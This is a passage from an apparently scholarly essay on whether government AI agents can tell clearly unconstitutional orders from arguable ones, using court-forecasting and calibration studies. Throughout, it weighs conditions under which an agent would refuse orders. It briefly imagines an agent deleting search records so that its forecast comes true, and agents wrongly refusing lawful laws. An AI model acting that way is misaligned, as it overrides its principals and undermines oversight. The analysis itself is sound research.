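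| Standard mentioned by the majority | Opinions | Laws struck down |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt | 14 | 0 |
| Clear error, but not reasonable doubt | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Neither | 126 | 35 (28%) |

The courts mentioned reasonable doubt in 14 of the opinions (9%) and struck down the law in none of them. This is unlikely to be chance, because the courts struck down laws in 26% of all the cases, and at that rate they would strike down none in 14 cases only about 1.5% of the time.

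The count alone can't show whether the standard led judges to uphold those 14 laws or whether they quoted it after they had already decided. Sanders thinks they quoted it afterward, and Spitzer thinks the same of modern courts. The better evidence for this view comes from opinions that struck down laws. If judges had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt before striking down a law, those opinions should explain that the challenger had met this burden. But a wider search of state high courts for the same years found only two majority opinions that used the standard and struck down the law. In Spitzer's less lopsided count for 2000 to 2020, 83% of the 677 state high court cases that used the phrase upheld the law.

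Historians who take the standard more seriously could reply that judges applied it without writing it down, though Sanders objects that nobody could prove such a claim wrong. Another reply comes from Christopher Green, whose 2015 study traced when each state's courts first used the language of clarity or reasonable doubt. Green thinks the two phrases meant much the same. In his account, both required judges to consider every argument for a law and explain what was wrong with it, but not to defer to the legislature on arguments they found faulty. A court could do this without using either phrase, so a word search would miss it.

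Sanders's research supports Webb's claim about how widely lawyers accepted the standard. Sanders found that courts in six states had used it earlier than Green and Webb thought. In Georgia, for example, they had used it by 1883 instead of 1902. Sanders directs a centre at the Institute for Justice that argues for more active judicial review, which may matter, but his appendix lists the cases so that others can check the count.

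### Which question to put to an AI

Farnsworth and colleagues found that people are less biased when they judge how others would read a text, while Solan and colleagues found that people are bad at judging how many others agree with them. These findings seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different errors and asked their questions differently. Solan's participants gave their own answer before estimating how many people shared it, which encouraged them to treat that answer as typical. The students in Farnsworth's study who judged what ordinary readers would think didn't have to choose a reading of their own first.

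This suggests asking an AI to forecast how many of 100 lawyers who have read the relevant cases would call an order unconstitutional, before asking for its own opinion. The AI could give that opinion in a separate session so that neither answer influences the other. The forecast should determine whether the order counts as clearly unconstitutional. If the AI's own opinion differs, it can still refer the order to a human lawyer.

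A developer could check such forecasts by surveying lawyers. In *Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments*, Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz (2017) proposed a similar method for contracts, which is to survey a large sample of the public and adopt the meaning that a majority supports. A bare majority would be far from enough to justify refusing a government order, but the same kind of survey could show whether nearly all respondents agreed.

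One weakness of this plan is that students' preferences affected their answers least when they thought about ordinary readers, who are the wrong group for most constitutional questions. Few of them have read *Carpenter*, and many might misjudge Order C, the taking of a house for a road. Informed lawyers are the right group, but people may idealise them as easily as they do judges, and predictions about judges stayed biased. Developers would have to test whether asking about lawyers works as well as asking about ordinary readers, and whether any of this holds for a language model, whose errors may have different causes.

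### Why human labels make an imperfect answer key

To test an agent, developers need orders that people have already labelled as clear or arguable. If a few lawyers write and label the examples, their labels may not match other people's judgments, as the replication by Waldon and colleagues shows. When the researchers expected most people to see a claim as covered, 89% of answers agreed, but when they expected most people to see it as not covered, only 72% did, even after excluding participants who gave the unexpected answer on both of their supposedly clear passages. In a few scenarios, the answers hardly differed between the three versions. The researchers concluded that they had shown some false consensus bias themselves.

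Agreement among a few labellers is weak evidence that an order is clearly unconstitutional. Suppose that 70% of lawyers would call an order unconstitutional, which makes it arguable. Three lawyers chosen at random would all call it unconstitutional about 34% of the time, and a developer relying on them would then wrongly record it as clear. By the same arithmetic as for test cases, about 60 independent lawyers must all agree to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the profession would dissent.

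Published opinions offer far more labels, but a judge may call a text "clear" or "ambiguous" for reasons other than how it reads. Garner observes in *Ambiguity in Law* that judges constantly talk about ambiguity but are reluctant to find it in the text before them. Finding ambiguity often has consequences, such as letting in outside evidence about what a contract meant, so a judge who wants to avoid them has a reason to call the text plain. Courts also disagree about whether conflicting rulings show that a text is ambiguous. An Ohio court held in 1934 that an insurance clause is ambiguous if courts in many places have read it in conflicting ways, but in 1992 a federal appeals court applying Ohio law refused to infer ambiguity from such conflicts.

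By Sanders's count, the courts in those six states struck down 39 laws, but a developer who searched their opinions for laws held unconstitutional "beyond a reasonable doubt" would find none. A model trained on the same opinions might learn that courts usually uphold the law when they use that phrase.

A better answer key would record how lawyers divided on each order instead of a single label. If 70 out of 100 lawyers call an order unconstitutional, the correct forecast is 70, and a forecast of 72 is good. A model that forecasts 99 agrees with the majority but would wrongly refuse the order as clearly unconstitutional.

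## Forecasts of court rulings checked against the rulings

Checking forecasts against court rulings avoids some of the problems with surveying lawyers. Nobody has to decide which lawyers are well informed, and the ruling shows whether each forecast was right. Scholars have scored forecasts of U.S. Supreme Court decisions this way for more than twenty years.

### The case for predicting courts

In an 1897 lecture, *The Path of the Law*, the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He advised students to look at the law as a "bad man" would, who doesn't care about morality and only wants to know what the courts will do to him. Stiglitz (2026) points out in *The Predictable Court* that this definition oddly leaves the law with less content when people forecast rulings poorly. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that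 Holmes had overlooked people who accept the law as a guide to conduct and aren't just trying to avoid penalties.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that someone who is unsure what the law requires may reasonably act on a prediction of how a court would rule, even if Holmes was wrong and law is more than such predictions. This approach is attractive for AI because courts already have the authority to settle disputes, including those in which the law is unclear. Most American lawyers also think that officials should give weight to what courts have said about the law, even when no judgment binds them directly.

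But Holmes's bad man is a poor model for a government's AI agent. Holmes described a legal duty as a prediction that a person who breaks it will "suffer in this or that way by judgment of the court". The prison warden who forged a doctor's note would probably suffer very little. An AI warden would suffer nothing, so by Holmes's definition it would have no duty to the prisoner. An agent should forecast whether a court would hold the act unlawful, and ignore the chance that anyone will be punished for it.

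This method helps little with questions that no court will hear, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent could apply the prediction theory to them. Order B, the analysis of every resident's phone location data, is an intermediate case. A court could rule on it, but only if somebody found out about the purchase and sued. The agent can forecast how the court would rule, as long as it doesn't treat the small chance of a lawsuit as a sign that the order is lawful.

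A capable agent could also make its own forecast come true. If it planned to delete the records of an illegal search, it could correctly predict that no court would rule against the government. O'Keefe and colleagues propose holding the agent to the limits of an "Erie guess", a federal judge's prediction of how a state's highest court would rule. The name comes from *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), under which federal courts generally apply state law to disputes between citizens of different states. Under those limits, the agent couldn't base its forecast on its plan to delete the records.

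It is less clear whether an Erie guess may rely on the justices' politics. A federal judge has to justify the guess in a written opinion, and is unlikely to write that a party will lose because most of the state's justices are conservatives. But models that forecast Supreme Court rulings learn patterns in the justices' behaviour. Stiglitz's model, for example, learned which justices tend to sympathise with criminal defendants, and how some justices vote when others ask hostile questions. An agent restricted to legal reasons could not use some of the information that makes such models accurate.

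### The Justice Department's 1994 opinion

The US government already has a rule that combines a legal judgment with a court forecast. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Presidential Authority to Decline to Execute Unconstitutional Statutes* (1994) advises presidents to start by presuming that a statute is valid, even if it seems to violate the Constitution. A president who expects the Supreme Court to uphold the statute should generally carry it out, regardless of their own view. The president may decline only after concluding both that the statute is unconstitutional and that the Court would probably agree.

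Even then, the president doesn't have to decline. The office advises weighing the harm to people's rights and to the president's powers, and whether obeying or refusing is more likely to get the question before a court.

An AI agent could use the same two conditions. The Treasury agent that has convinced itself paper money is unconstitutional would meet the first but not the second, so it would keep printing. An agent that expected the Court to strike down an order, but for reasons the agent thought were wrong, would meet only the second and would also comply. The combined rule therefore produces fewer refusals than either condition alone.

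The word "probably" sets a lower standard for the forecast than earlier advice did. Under a 1977 memorandum, the president was to resolve doubts in favour of a statute unless it was clearly unconstitutional. According to a 1993 opinion, reproduced on the Medical and Public Health Law Site, the department had advised each of the last three administrations that a president may decline to enforce a "clearly unconstitutional law".

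The 1994 opinion is more permissive when a statute limits the president's own powers:

| Type of statute | When the president may decline to carry it out |
|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | The president thinks it unconstitutional and expects that the Court would probably agree |
| Statute limiting the president's powers | The president thinks it unconstitutional and isn't convinced that the Court would disagree |
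| Statute limiting the president's powers that courts are unlikely to review | The president thinks it unconstitutional |

The office explains that if presidents always obeyed such statutes, the Supreme Court might never get to review them. Its main example is *Myers v. United States* (1926). A statute required the Senate's consent to remove certain postmasters, but President Wilson removed one without it. No Supreme Court precedent settled the question at the time. The Court later held that the statute was unconstitutional, with three justices dissenting.

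That argument has some force, but the office works for the president, and its rule gives the president the most leeway where no court is likely to intervene. An AI agent that followed the same rule would accept a president's view of presidential power in the cases where an independent check matters most. The agent has good reason to refer an order to someone else when the order depends on such a view and no court is likely to review the order.

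Some scholars, known as departmentalists, deny that courts have the last word on the constitution and think each branch of government must interpret it for itself. They have a strong example in *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Congress banned it there anyway in 1862. An agent that relied on court forecasts might well have refused to enforce the ban.

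The example shows that a court's likely ruling isn't always the best reading of the constitution. But departmentalism does little to help an agent judge a president's order. If the agent must accept the president's interpretation of the constitution, it has no grounds to refuse anything the president believes is lawful.

### Early models and human crowds

Stiglitz describes a contest that Ruger and colleagues (2004) held between a computer program and legal experts to forecast the Supreme Court's rulings in its 2002 term. The program used only six facts about each case, such as which appeals court it came from, what kind of party was appealing, and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The experts were 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields. The program got 75% of the cases right and the experts got 59%. The majority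 forecast among the experts on each case was right 66% of the time.

The program's input included no arguments, so it couldn't distinguish a good constitutional argument from a bad one. A forecaster can therefore be accurate without understanding the law, but an agent meant to follow the law would presumably need to understand it.

Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, extended this approach to nearly two centuries of decisions. Their random forest, a method that combines the outputs of many simple decision trees, correctly predicted 70% of case outcomes and 72% of individual justices' votes.

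People have since done better when they could follow a case until its end. Josh Blackman, one of the researchers on that project, started an online prediction league called FantasySCOTUS in 2009. Its players' combined forecasts were right in 81%, 75% and 83% of cases in the 2021, 2022 and 2023 terms, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations to Brady Kelly, Back-to-Back Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS*. They were right in 76% of cases in the 2024 term, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). The best individual players have reached about 85%, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026).

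These scores are less impressive than they look. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases and tends to choose ones in which the justices suspect the lower court made a mistake. Someone who predicted a reversal in every case would have been right 73% of the time in the 2024 term, only three points behind the FantasySCOTUS crowd.

### A language model on the 2024 term

Stiglitz started with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. For each case, the model received information from the lower court's decision, the written briefs and the transcript of oral argument. It estimated the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. Simulations turned those estimates into a probability that the Court as a whole would reverse.

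Stiglitz tested the model on the 2024 term, which was not in its training data. Keeping whole terms separate matters because cases in the same term share a political climate, so a model trained on some of them would have an unfair advantage in predicting the rest. Unlike the human players, the model couldn't use news commentary or the date of the decision.

| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes right | Cases right |
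|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Same model, trained without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| Katz and colleagues' method | 68% | 75% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method | 68% | 72% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Always guessing reversal | 65% | 73% |

The model predicted 46 of 56 cases correctly, five more than always guessing reversal would have. It correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only seven of the 15 cases in which the Court affirmed the lower court. With only 56 cases from one term, we can't tell how large its lead would be in other terms. Stiglitz also used other language models to extract information from the filings. If any of them had trained on text written after the rulings, the data could contain hints of the outcomes. Stiglitz has also posted live forecasts for the 2025 term, which avoid that risk.

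The model was well calibrated. Its probabilities for votes were off by about six percentage points on average (an expected calibration error of 0.058). Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.17. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of being for reversal, the actual rate that term, would have scored about 0.23, and one who was always certain of reversal would have scored 0.35. The model's probabilities were therefore informative, but less so than the comparison with 0.35 suggests.

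The model was right in every case where it was at least 75% confident. Stiglitz found that its case forecasts roughly fitted a bell curve centred on a 65% chance of reversal, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On that curve, about 14 of the 56 forecasts would be above 75%, and 14 correct answers are consistent with an error rate of nearly 20%. Only about one forecast would be above 95%, so the test shows almost nothing about how reliable the model is at the level of confidence an agent might need before refusing an order.

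The results without oral argument are more discouraging for an agent. To measure how much the transcripts helped, Stiglitz trained a second version of the model without them. Its accuracy on cases fell to 71%, slightly worse than always guessing reversal. An agent that receives an order has no oral argument transcript and usually no briefs or lower court decision, so it would have to forecast with much less information than even this weaker model had.

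### Predictable rulings and unanimous rulings

Stiglitz's results by vote margin suggest that the easiest rulings to predict are not those on which the justices agreed, and that an agent therefore can't use a confident forecast as a substitute for consensus. The table leaves out one case that the Court decided 6–2.

| Final vote | Cases | Votes the model got right | Cases the model got right | Cases the FantasySCOTUS crowd got right |
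|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 75% | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 75% | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| 5–4 | 8 | 68% | 75% | 75% |

The model did worse on 7–2 decisions (six of ten right) than on 5–4 decisions (six of eight), and so did the human crowd. These groups are so small that the difference in the model's results could easily be chance. The comparison between 6–3 and unanimous decisions uses more votes. The model correctly predicted 86% of individual votes in 6–3 cases but only 75% in unanimous ones.

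The likely reason is that many 6–3 decisions divide the six conservative justices from the three liberals, a pattern that is easy to learn. Unanimous decisions often concern technical questions on which the justices have no strong prior views, or are decided on a procedural point that neither side emphasised. Stiglitz also found that the model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial rulings, but in only 67% of those decided from March to May.

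Unanimous decisions to affirm were especially hard for the model to predict. Stiglitz reports that it predicted only one of six. Those five mistakes don't quite fit the 87% in the table, which implies only three among all the unanimous cases. The model seems to have defaulted to predicting reversal when it had little information about a case.

An AI that refused orders based on confident forecasts of court rulings would tend to refuse when the justices divide along political lines, and might hesitate over an order that seven justices would strike down.

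Accuracy also varied by subject:

| Subject | Cases | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 69% | 60% |
| Economic activity | 16 | 71% | 75% |
| First Amendment | 4 | 75% | 75% |
| Civil rights | 8 | 75% | 100% |
| Judicial power | 12 | 77% | 92% |
| Due process | 3 | 88% | 100% |

Criminal procedure, which includes most disputes about police searches, had the lowest accuracy. Order B may therefore be hard to forecast, although the sample is only ten cases. Stiglitz suggests that an area of law may be hard to predict because judges have a lot of discretion in it, because the model knows less about it, or because its cases are unusual. Defendants facing prison have good reason to pursue weak arguments that a company would drop, so criminal cases may raise more questions on which the law is unclear.

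### General-purpose models on the 2025 term

A government is more likely to use a general-purpose model than one trained specially on the Supreme Court. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in the 2025 term. All four are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

The models predicted some parts of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington found that the usual measures overstated how well the models did. Much of the models' accuracy on individual justices came from patterns in which justices usually vote together, with little analysis of the case itself.

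For example, suppose a model predicts in every case that the six conservative justices will vote to reverse and the three liberals to affirm. If the Court divides exactly that way in half its cases and reverses unanimously in the other half, the model gets all nine votes right in the first group and six of nine in the second. It predicts 83% of the votes correctly while using no information about the individual cases.

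The four models also predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes an informal test with a similar result. Given the briefs from the 2024 term, a popular AI model predicted that 21% of cases would be unanimous and 42% would be decided 6–3. The Court decided 42% unanimously and, by Stiglitz's count, nine cases, or about 16%, by 6–3.

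An agent that expects the justices to split politically over an order will probably treat the order as arguable, even if all nine would strike it down, and so could wrongly comply. This bias would matter most for prominent orders, because the model has read a lot of partisan argument about them.

Judged by accuracy alone, language models can look good at forecasting Supreme Court rulings. Stiglitz cites a study by Haim and colleagues (2026), who prompted several general-purpose models to forecast the 2023 term. The models got between 76% and 82% of cases right, close to the FantasySCOTUS crowd's 83%. *The Economist* also set up a public contest between people and language models, hosted by Good Judgment Open as the *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*. It covered several of the term's most consequential cases. Such a contest can show who is better at forecasting famous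 disputes, but an agent would mostly handle orders that never make the news.

### A forecast of *Chatrie*

National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published three AI forecasts of *Chatrie v. United States* on 17 June 2026, twelve days before the Supreme Court decided the case. The case concerned police access to Google's location records, so it is also the closest precedent for Order B. The testers gave the same briefs, court records and argument transcript to CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé, which are commercial legal products. They used one prompt, ran each product once, and did not say which product made which forecast.

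All three predicted that the Court would reverse. This was hard to predict because 14 of the 15 appeals judges had voted to let the evidence stand, though for different reasons. Press coverage of the oral argument also suggested that the Court would affirm. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, notes that the Associated Press thought the justices seemed inclined to allow this use of location data.

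The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the lower court's judgment 6–3. Two products had predicted a 5–4 reversal and were wrong only about Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority. The third had predicted 7–2 and was wrong only about Justice Barrett, who dissented.

They also predicted some of the justices' reasons well. All three expected Justice Gorsuch to rely on property rights. Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, reports that he asked whether the records counted as Chatrie's own "papers or effects". Two expected Justice Barrett to stress that users choose to share their location with Google, as she did in her dissent.

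But the products were less accurate about what the Court would decide. They predicted that it would find fault with the warrant, mainly because the warrant let police ask for more data in later stages without going back to a judge. Two justices in the majority, Jackson and Sotomayor, thought the later stages were unlawful, but the majority opinion left that question open. All three products had also made predictions about the exception for police who act in good faith, which the opinion didn't address, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

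A scorer would count all three forecasts as correct. But a police department's AI agent deciding whether to carry out this warrant would need to know whether the warrant was constitutional, which the Court didn't say. Always guessing reversal would also have predicted *Chatrie* correctly, without helping the agent judge the warrant.

### Disputed cases and forecasts of reversal

Supreme Court cases are an unusual sample of legal questions. Priest and Klein (1984) argued that when both sides can tell who will win, they normally settle to save the expense of a lawsuit, so the cases that remain tend to be close. The Supreme Court then selects from these, preferring decisions it may want to reverse. Stiglitz's forecasts fit this account, since many were somewhat above 50% and very few cases looked like certain losses for either side.

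Order A, closing a newspaper because it has criticised the president, would probably never be in the sample. A trial judge would block it, an appeals court would agree, and the Supreme Court would have little reason to take the case. Order C, taking a house for a road with compensation, would be missing because it is so clearly lawful that few owners would pay for an appeal. A forecaster's record at the Supreme Court is therefore weak evidence of how well it would recognise either order. The forecaster may do much better on these orders, since Stiglitz thinks the Court's cases are probably the least predictable in the legal system, but we couldn't confirm that from the Court's rulings.

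The sample does include a few exceptions. In *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the administration asked the Court to uphold its restrictions on birthright citizenship. Feldman reports that a *Washington Post* analysis published before the argument gave the administration an extremely low chance of winning. It lost, with justices from both political camps against it. A president who insists on defending a weak order can therefore bring it to the Supreme Court. But a correct prediction by human experts in one case is only limited evidence of whether an AI can recognise such orders.

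*Barbara* also shows why a forecast of reversal is the wrong measure for an agent judging whether an order is constitutional. The administration had brought the appeal, so always guessing reversal would have wrongly predicted a win for the administration. Stiglitz's model made the same kind of error when it had little other information. If lower courts have blocked an unconstitutional order and the government appeals, a bias towards reversal makes the order look lawful.

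When lower courts have upheld the government's action, the bias is instead toward predicting that the Supreme Court will strike it down. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the appeals court had upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Stiglitz's model predicted a reversal, but the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed. An agent that treated the prediction as a finding that the law was unconstitutional might have refused to enforce one that all nine justices upheld.

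A developer could correct part of this by having the model forecast whether the court will hold the government's action unconstitutional, regardless of which side won in the lower court. They could also test the model on trial court rulings, where easy cases are more common. National Law Review predicts that routine cases will be easier for AI tools, but notes that the tools usually have less information about individual trial judges than about Supreme Court justices. The test should also exclude the lower court opinions, briefs and transcripts that an agent wouldn't have when it received the order.

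A forecaster that passed these tests could still miss a change in a court's direction, because it would have learned from past decisions. Stiglitz thinks a model in the early 1950s would probably have predicted that the families would lose *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case that ended legal segregation in public schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued for them, also doubted he had the votes.

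Agents that rely on forecasts can also stop a government from asking courts to reconsider an old rule. In *Myers*, the Court could strike down the limit on removing postmasters because President Wilson had defied it. If agents refuse every order they expect a court to reject, officials will have fewer chances to bring such cases. That may be acceptable when an order would injure someone, but it is harder to justify when the dispute is about who may dismiss a postmaster.

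The rulings may also stop being an independent check on the forecasts. Stiglitz reports that Chief Justice Roberts worries a judge might need "a great deal of courage" to rule against a confident algorithm. If judges start consulting the same models as government agencies, the forecasts will look more accurate even if the models are no better at law.

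## Experiments: does a model's confidence match its accuracy on legal questions?

The probability test depends on an agent's own estimates, and there was little reason to trust those of early language models. Dahl and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, found that GPT-4 and similar models gave false answers to more than half of the study's legal questions. The models also struggled to recognise their own errors, according to Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. Newer models are more accurate, but they could still be just as sure of their remaining mistakes.

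### Ways of measuring confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. If it answers in words, such as "probably" or "almost certainly", people will read different probabilities into the same phrase, as Yeh, Dong and colleagues point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026).

A model's own use of these phrases also varies. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of general questions. They estimated a model's underlying confidence in a statement by asking the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted it. They calculated the average confidence behind each hedging phrase. For GPT-5, this average was off by about 11 percentage points on new questions of the same kind and by about 26 points on questions of a different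 kind. If an agency told an AI agent to refuse orders that were "almost certainly" unconstitutional, the phrase might stand for a different level of confidence when the order concerned censorship than when it concerned a tax seizure.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number avoids the problem of vocabulary, but the number may be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of general tasks, found that models, like people, were overconfident on average: their confidence exceeded their accuracy.

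Developers can also measure confidence using the model's output probabilities. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so if the prompt asks whether an order is unlawful and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as the model's confidence that it is. But Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, notes that neither training a model to predict text nor training it on people's preferences requires these probabilities to match how often its answers are right. The probabilities can also mislead when the model reasons before it answers, because once it has written three paragraphs arguing that the order is unlawful, it will give "yes" a probability close to 1 even if the argument is weak.

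A decision model, a newer type of system, returns a probability for each option it is given instead of writing an answer. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026 and trains it to give probabilities that match outcomes.

The last method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less likely word. If the model gives "unconstitutional" a probability $p$ and "constitutional" the rest, then at temperature $T$ the share of answers that say "unconstitutional" is

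$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

If $p$ is 60%, about 60 of 100 answers will be "unconstitutional" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 about 69 will be, and as the temperature approaches zero all 100 will be, although the model's underlying probability hasn't changed. Asking repeatedly also won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If it has learned a wrong rule, it will probably apply that rule in all 100 answers.

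### When the right precedent is missing

CaseHOLD is a standard test built from American court opinions. When judges cite a case, they often summarise its holding (what the court decided) in brackets. The test removes that summary and asks the model to choose the correct summary from five options.

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, changed the test to find out what models do when the right holding isn't among the options. Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, and added a sixth option, "none", to every question. Demir ran the new test on four decision models and six ordinary language models. The table gives the results for six of the ten.

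| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30% | 26% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 57% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% |

In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir also asked GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence. The model's expected calibration error was 0.29. When none of the holdings was right but the model chose one anyway, its average confidence was 91%.

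That result matters for orders that no court has ruled on. No decision settles whether the government may buy location data, as in Order B. If asked to name one, a model that behaved as GPT-6 Luna did in the pilot might name *Carpenter* and report 91% confidence. It could then refuse or comply, depending on how it read *Carpenter*, but either way it would treat an open question as settled.

Most of the models tested were small, cheap versions, and Demir ran the ordinary language models with little or no reasoning, so larger models may do better. The strongest models tested could identify about three in four holdings from the case citation alone. They had evidently learned much of the case law in training, which wouldn't help with an order that raises a new question. But this knowledge probably didn't inflate the scores much, because removing names and citations from the passages lowered the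 scores by at most six percentage points.

Developers can train a model to be better calibrated. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, started with an ECE of 0.504 on the changed test. Demir trained it on 10,000 questions to imitate Jev's probabilities, without giving it the correct answers, and its ECE fell to 0.025. The trained model still chose a wrong holding in 31% of the questions where none was right. With good calibration, most such mistakes should come with low confidence, so the agent can refer those questions to a lawyer.

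Many questions may have to be referred to a person. Demir looked for the best way to combine a decision model with an ordinary one, assuming that a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review. For most pairs of models, the best policy sent more than half of the questions to a person. Wrong citations then fell to about 2% or less.

### Human rights cases

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects many of the same rights as the US Constitution. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, August 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could predict the court's decisions. Each model read the facts of 200 cases and gave the probability of a violation in each. The court had found at least one violation in half of them. Each model also scored every paragraph of facts separately,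 and Saka combined those scores in several ways.

| Source of the probability | Opus 4.8 Brier | Opus 4.8 ECE | GPT-5.5 Brier | GPT-5.5 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate for the whole case | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.207 | 0.205 |
| Plain average of its paragraph scores | 0.205 | 0.160 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| Paragraph scores combined by formula | 0.451 | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.463 |

The models' own estimates were only somewhat better than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25, and they were less well calibrated than Stiglitz's forecasts of Supreme Court votes. Both models ranked cases by likelihood of a violation about as well as a simple program that counts words. Given one case with a violation and one without, the program and Opus 4.8 each ranked the case with the violation higher 83% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 85% of the time.

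The bottom row shows what can go wrong when a developer tries to improve on a model's estimate. One of Saka's formulas starts from the share of cases in the training data that ended in a violation, $b$, and updates the odds with each paragraph's score $p_i$:

$$\text{odds of a violation} = \frac{b}{1-b}\prod_i \frac{p_i/b}{(1-p_i)/(1-b)}.$$

In the training data $b$ was about 0.9, but in the test sample it was 0.5. When $b$ is 0.9, a paragraph that the model scores at 50% divides the odds of a violation by about nine. Twenty such paragraphs would make a violation look almost impossible, even though none of them favours either outcome. Saka describes the formula as pulling cases towards a violation, but by this arithmetic it would do so only if paragraphs typically scored above 90%. The formula also treats 20 paragraphs about the same events as independent evidence, so the combined probability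 soon approaches 0% or 100%.

Another formula, Dempster–Shafer combination, can leave some of the belief from each paragraph uncommitted. It was less accurate than chance on the cases where its confidence was highest. A developer might well have an agent score an order on ten legal factors and combine the scores with a formula like these. That design needs its own calibration test, even if the underlying model has passed one.

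Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, argues that such systems are more useful for deciding which cases a person should review. A tuned version decided only the cases it was surest about and was right in 96.8% of them. Its wrong decisions amounted to 0.5% of all cases. Together, these figures imply that it decided about one case in six and left the rest to people. The 96.8% is less impressive given that always guessing "violation" would have been right in about 90% of the cases in that test.

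The facts came from the Court's judgments, where judges may emphasise the facts that support their decision. An agent will usually get its facts from the official who wants the order carried out, and that official has a reason to emphasise different facts.

### How often the most confident answers are wrong

For an agent with a 95% threshold, the error rate among its most confident answers matters more than its average calibration. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) came close to measuring this error rate in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* They gave the consumer versions of three AI systems 60 short disputes in Indian contract law, asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each, and counted the wrong verdicts with a score of 9 or 10.

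| System | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Share of all 60 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 31.7% |

Each share is a percentage of all 60 disputes, so the error rate among the confident answers alone must be at least as high. So none of the three systems could safely treat a 9 or 10 as passing a 95% threshold. The prompt may have made the problem worse by telling each system to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict. An agency that wants an agent to report its doubts honestly should avoid such instructions.

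Many of the errors involved a change in the law. In 2018 India's parliament made it easier to get a court order forcing the other side to carry out a contract, by reducing courts' discretion to refuse. On ten questions about this and related changes, ChatGPT was right seven times, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On the ten basic questions about offer and acceptance, every system was right at least eight times. John and colleagues doubt that the systems lacked information about the amendment. They suspect that decades of older judgments outweighed it. The same could happen with *Chatrie*. A model may have been trained on the decision and still follow the much larger body of writing according to which people lose their privacy in data they share with a company.

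Results are better outside law. In *Alvorada-Bench*, Godoy (2025) gave 20 models 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and found their stated confidence well calibrated. When the models reported high confidence, they were right more than 90% of the time. But exam questions have agreed answers and many years of published solutions, and a figure just above 90% would still be too low for a 95% threshold.

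A developer might choose a confidence threshold by testing an agent at several levels and picking the lowest one at which its accuracy reached 95%. This method favours levels that reached 95% partly by luck. Brom tried it with decision models on a range of everyday classification tasks, such as working out what a user wants from a message. In 147 of 190 tests, the chosen threshold missed the target accuracy on further data. A stricter method, which accepts a threshold only if chance is an unlikely explanation for its results, met the target in all 190 tests, but it failed in some cases on newly collected examples.

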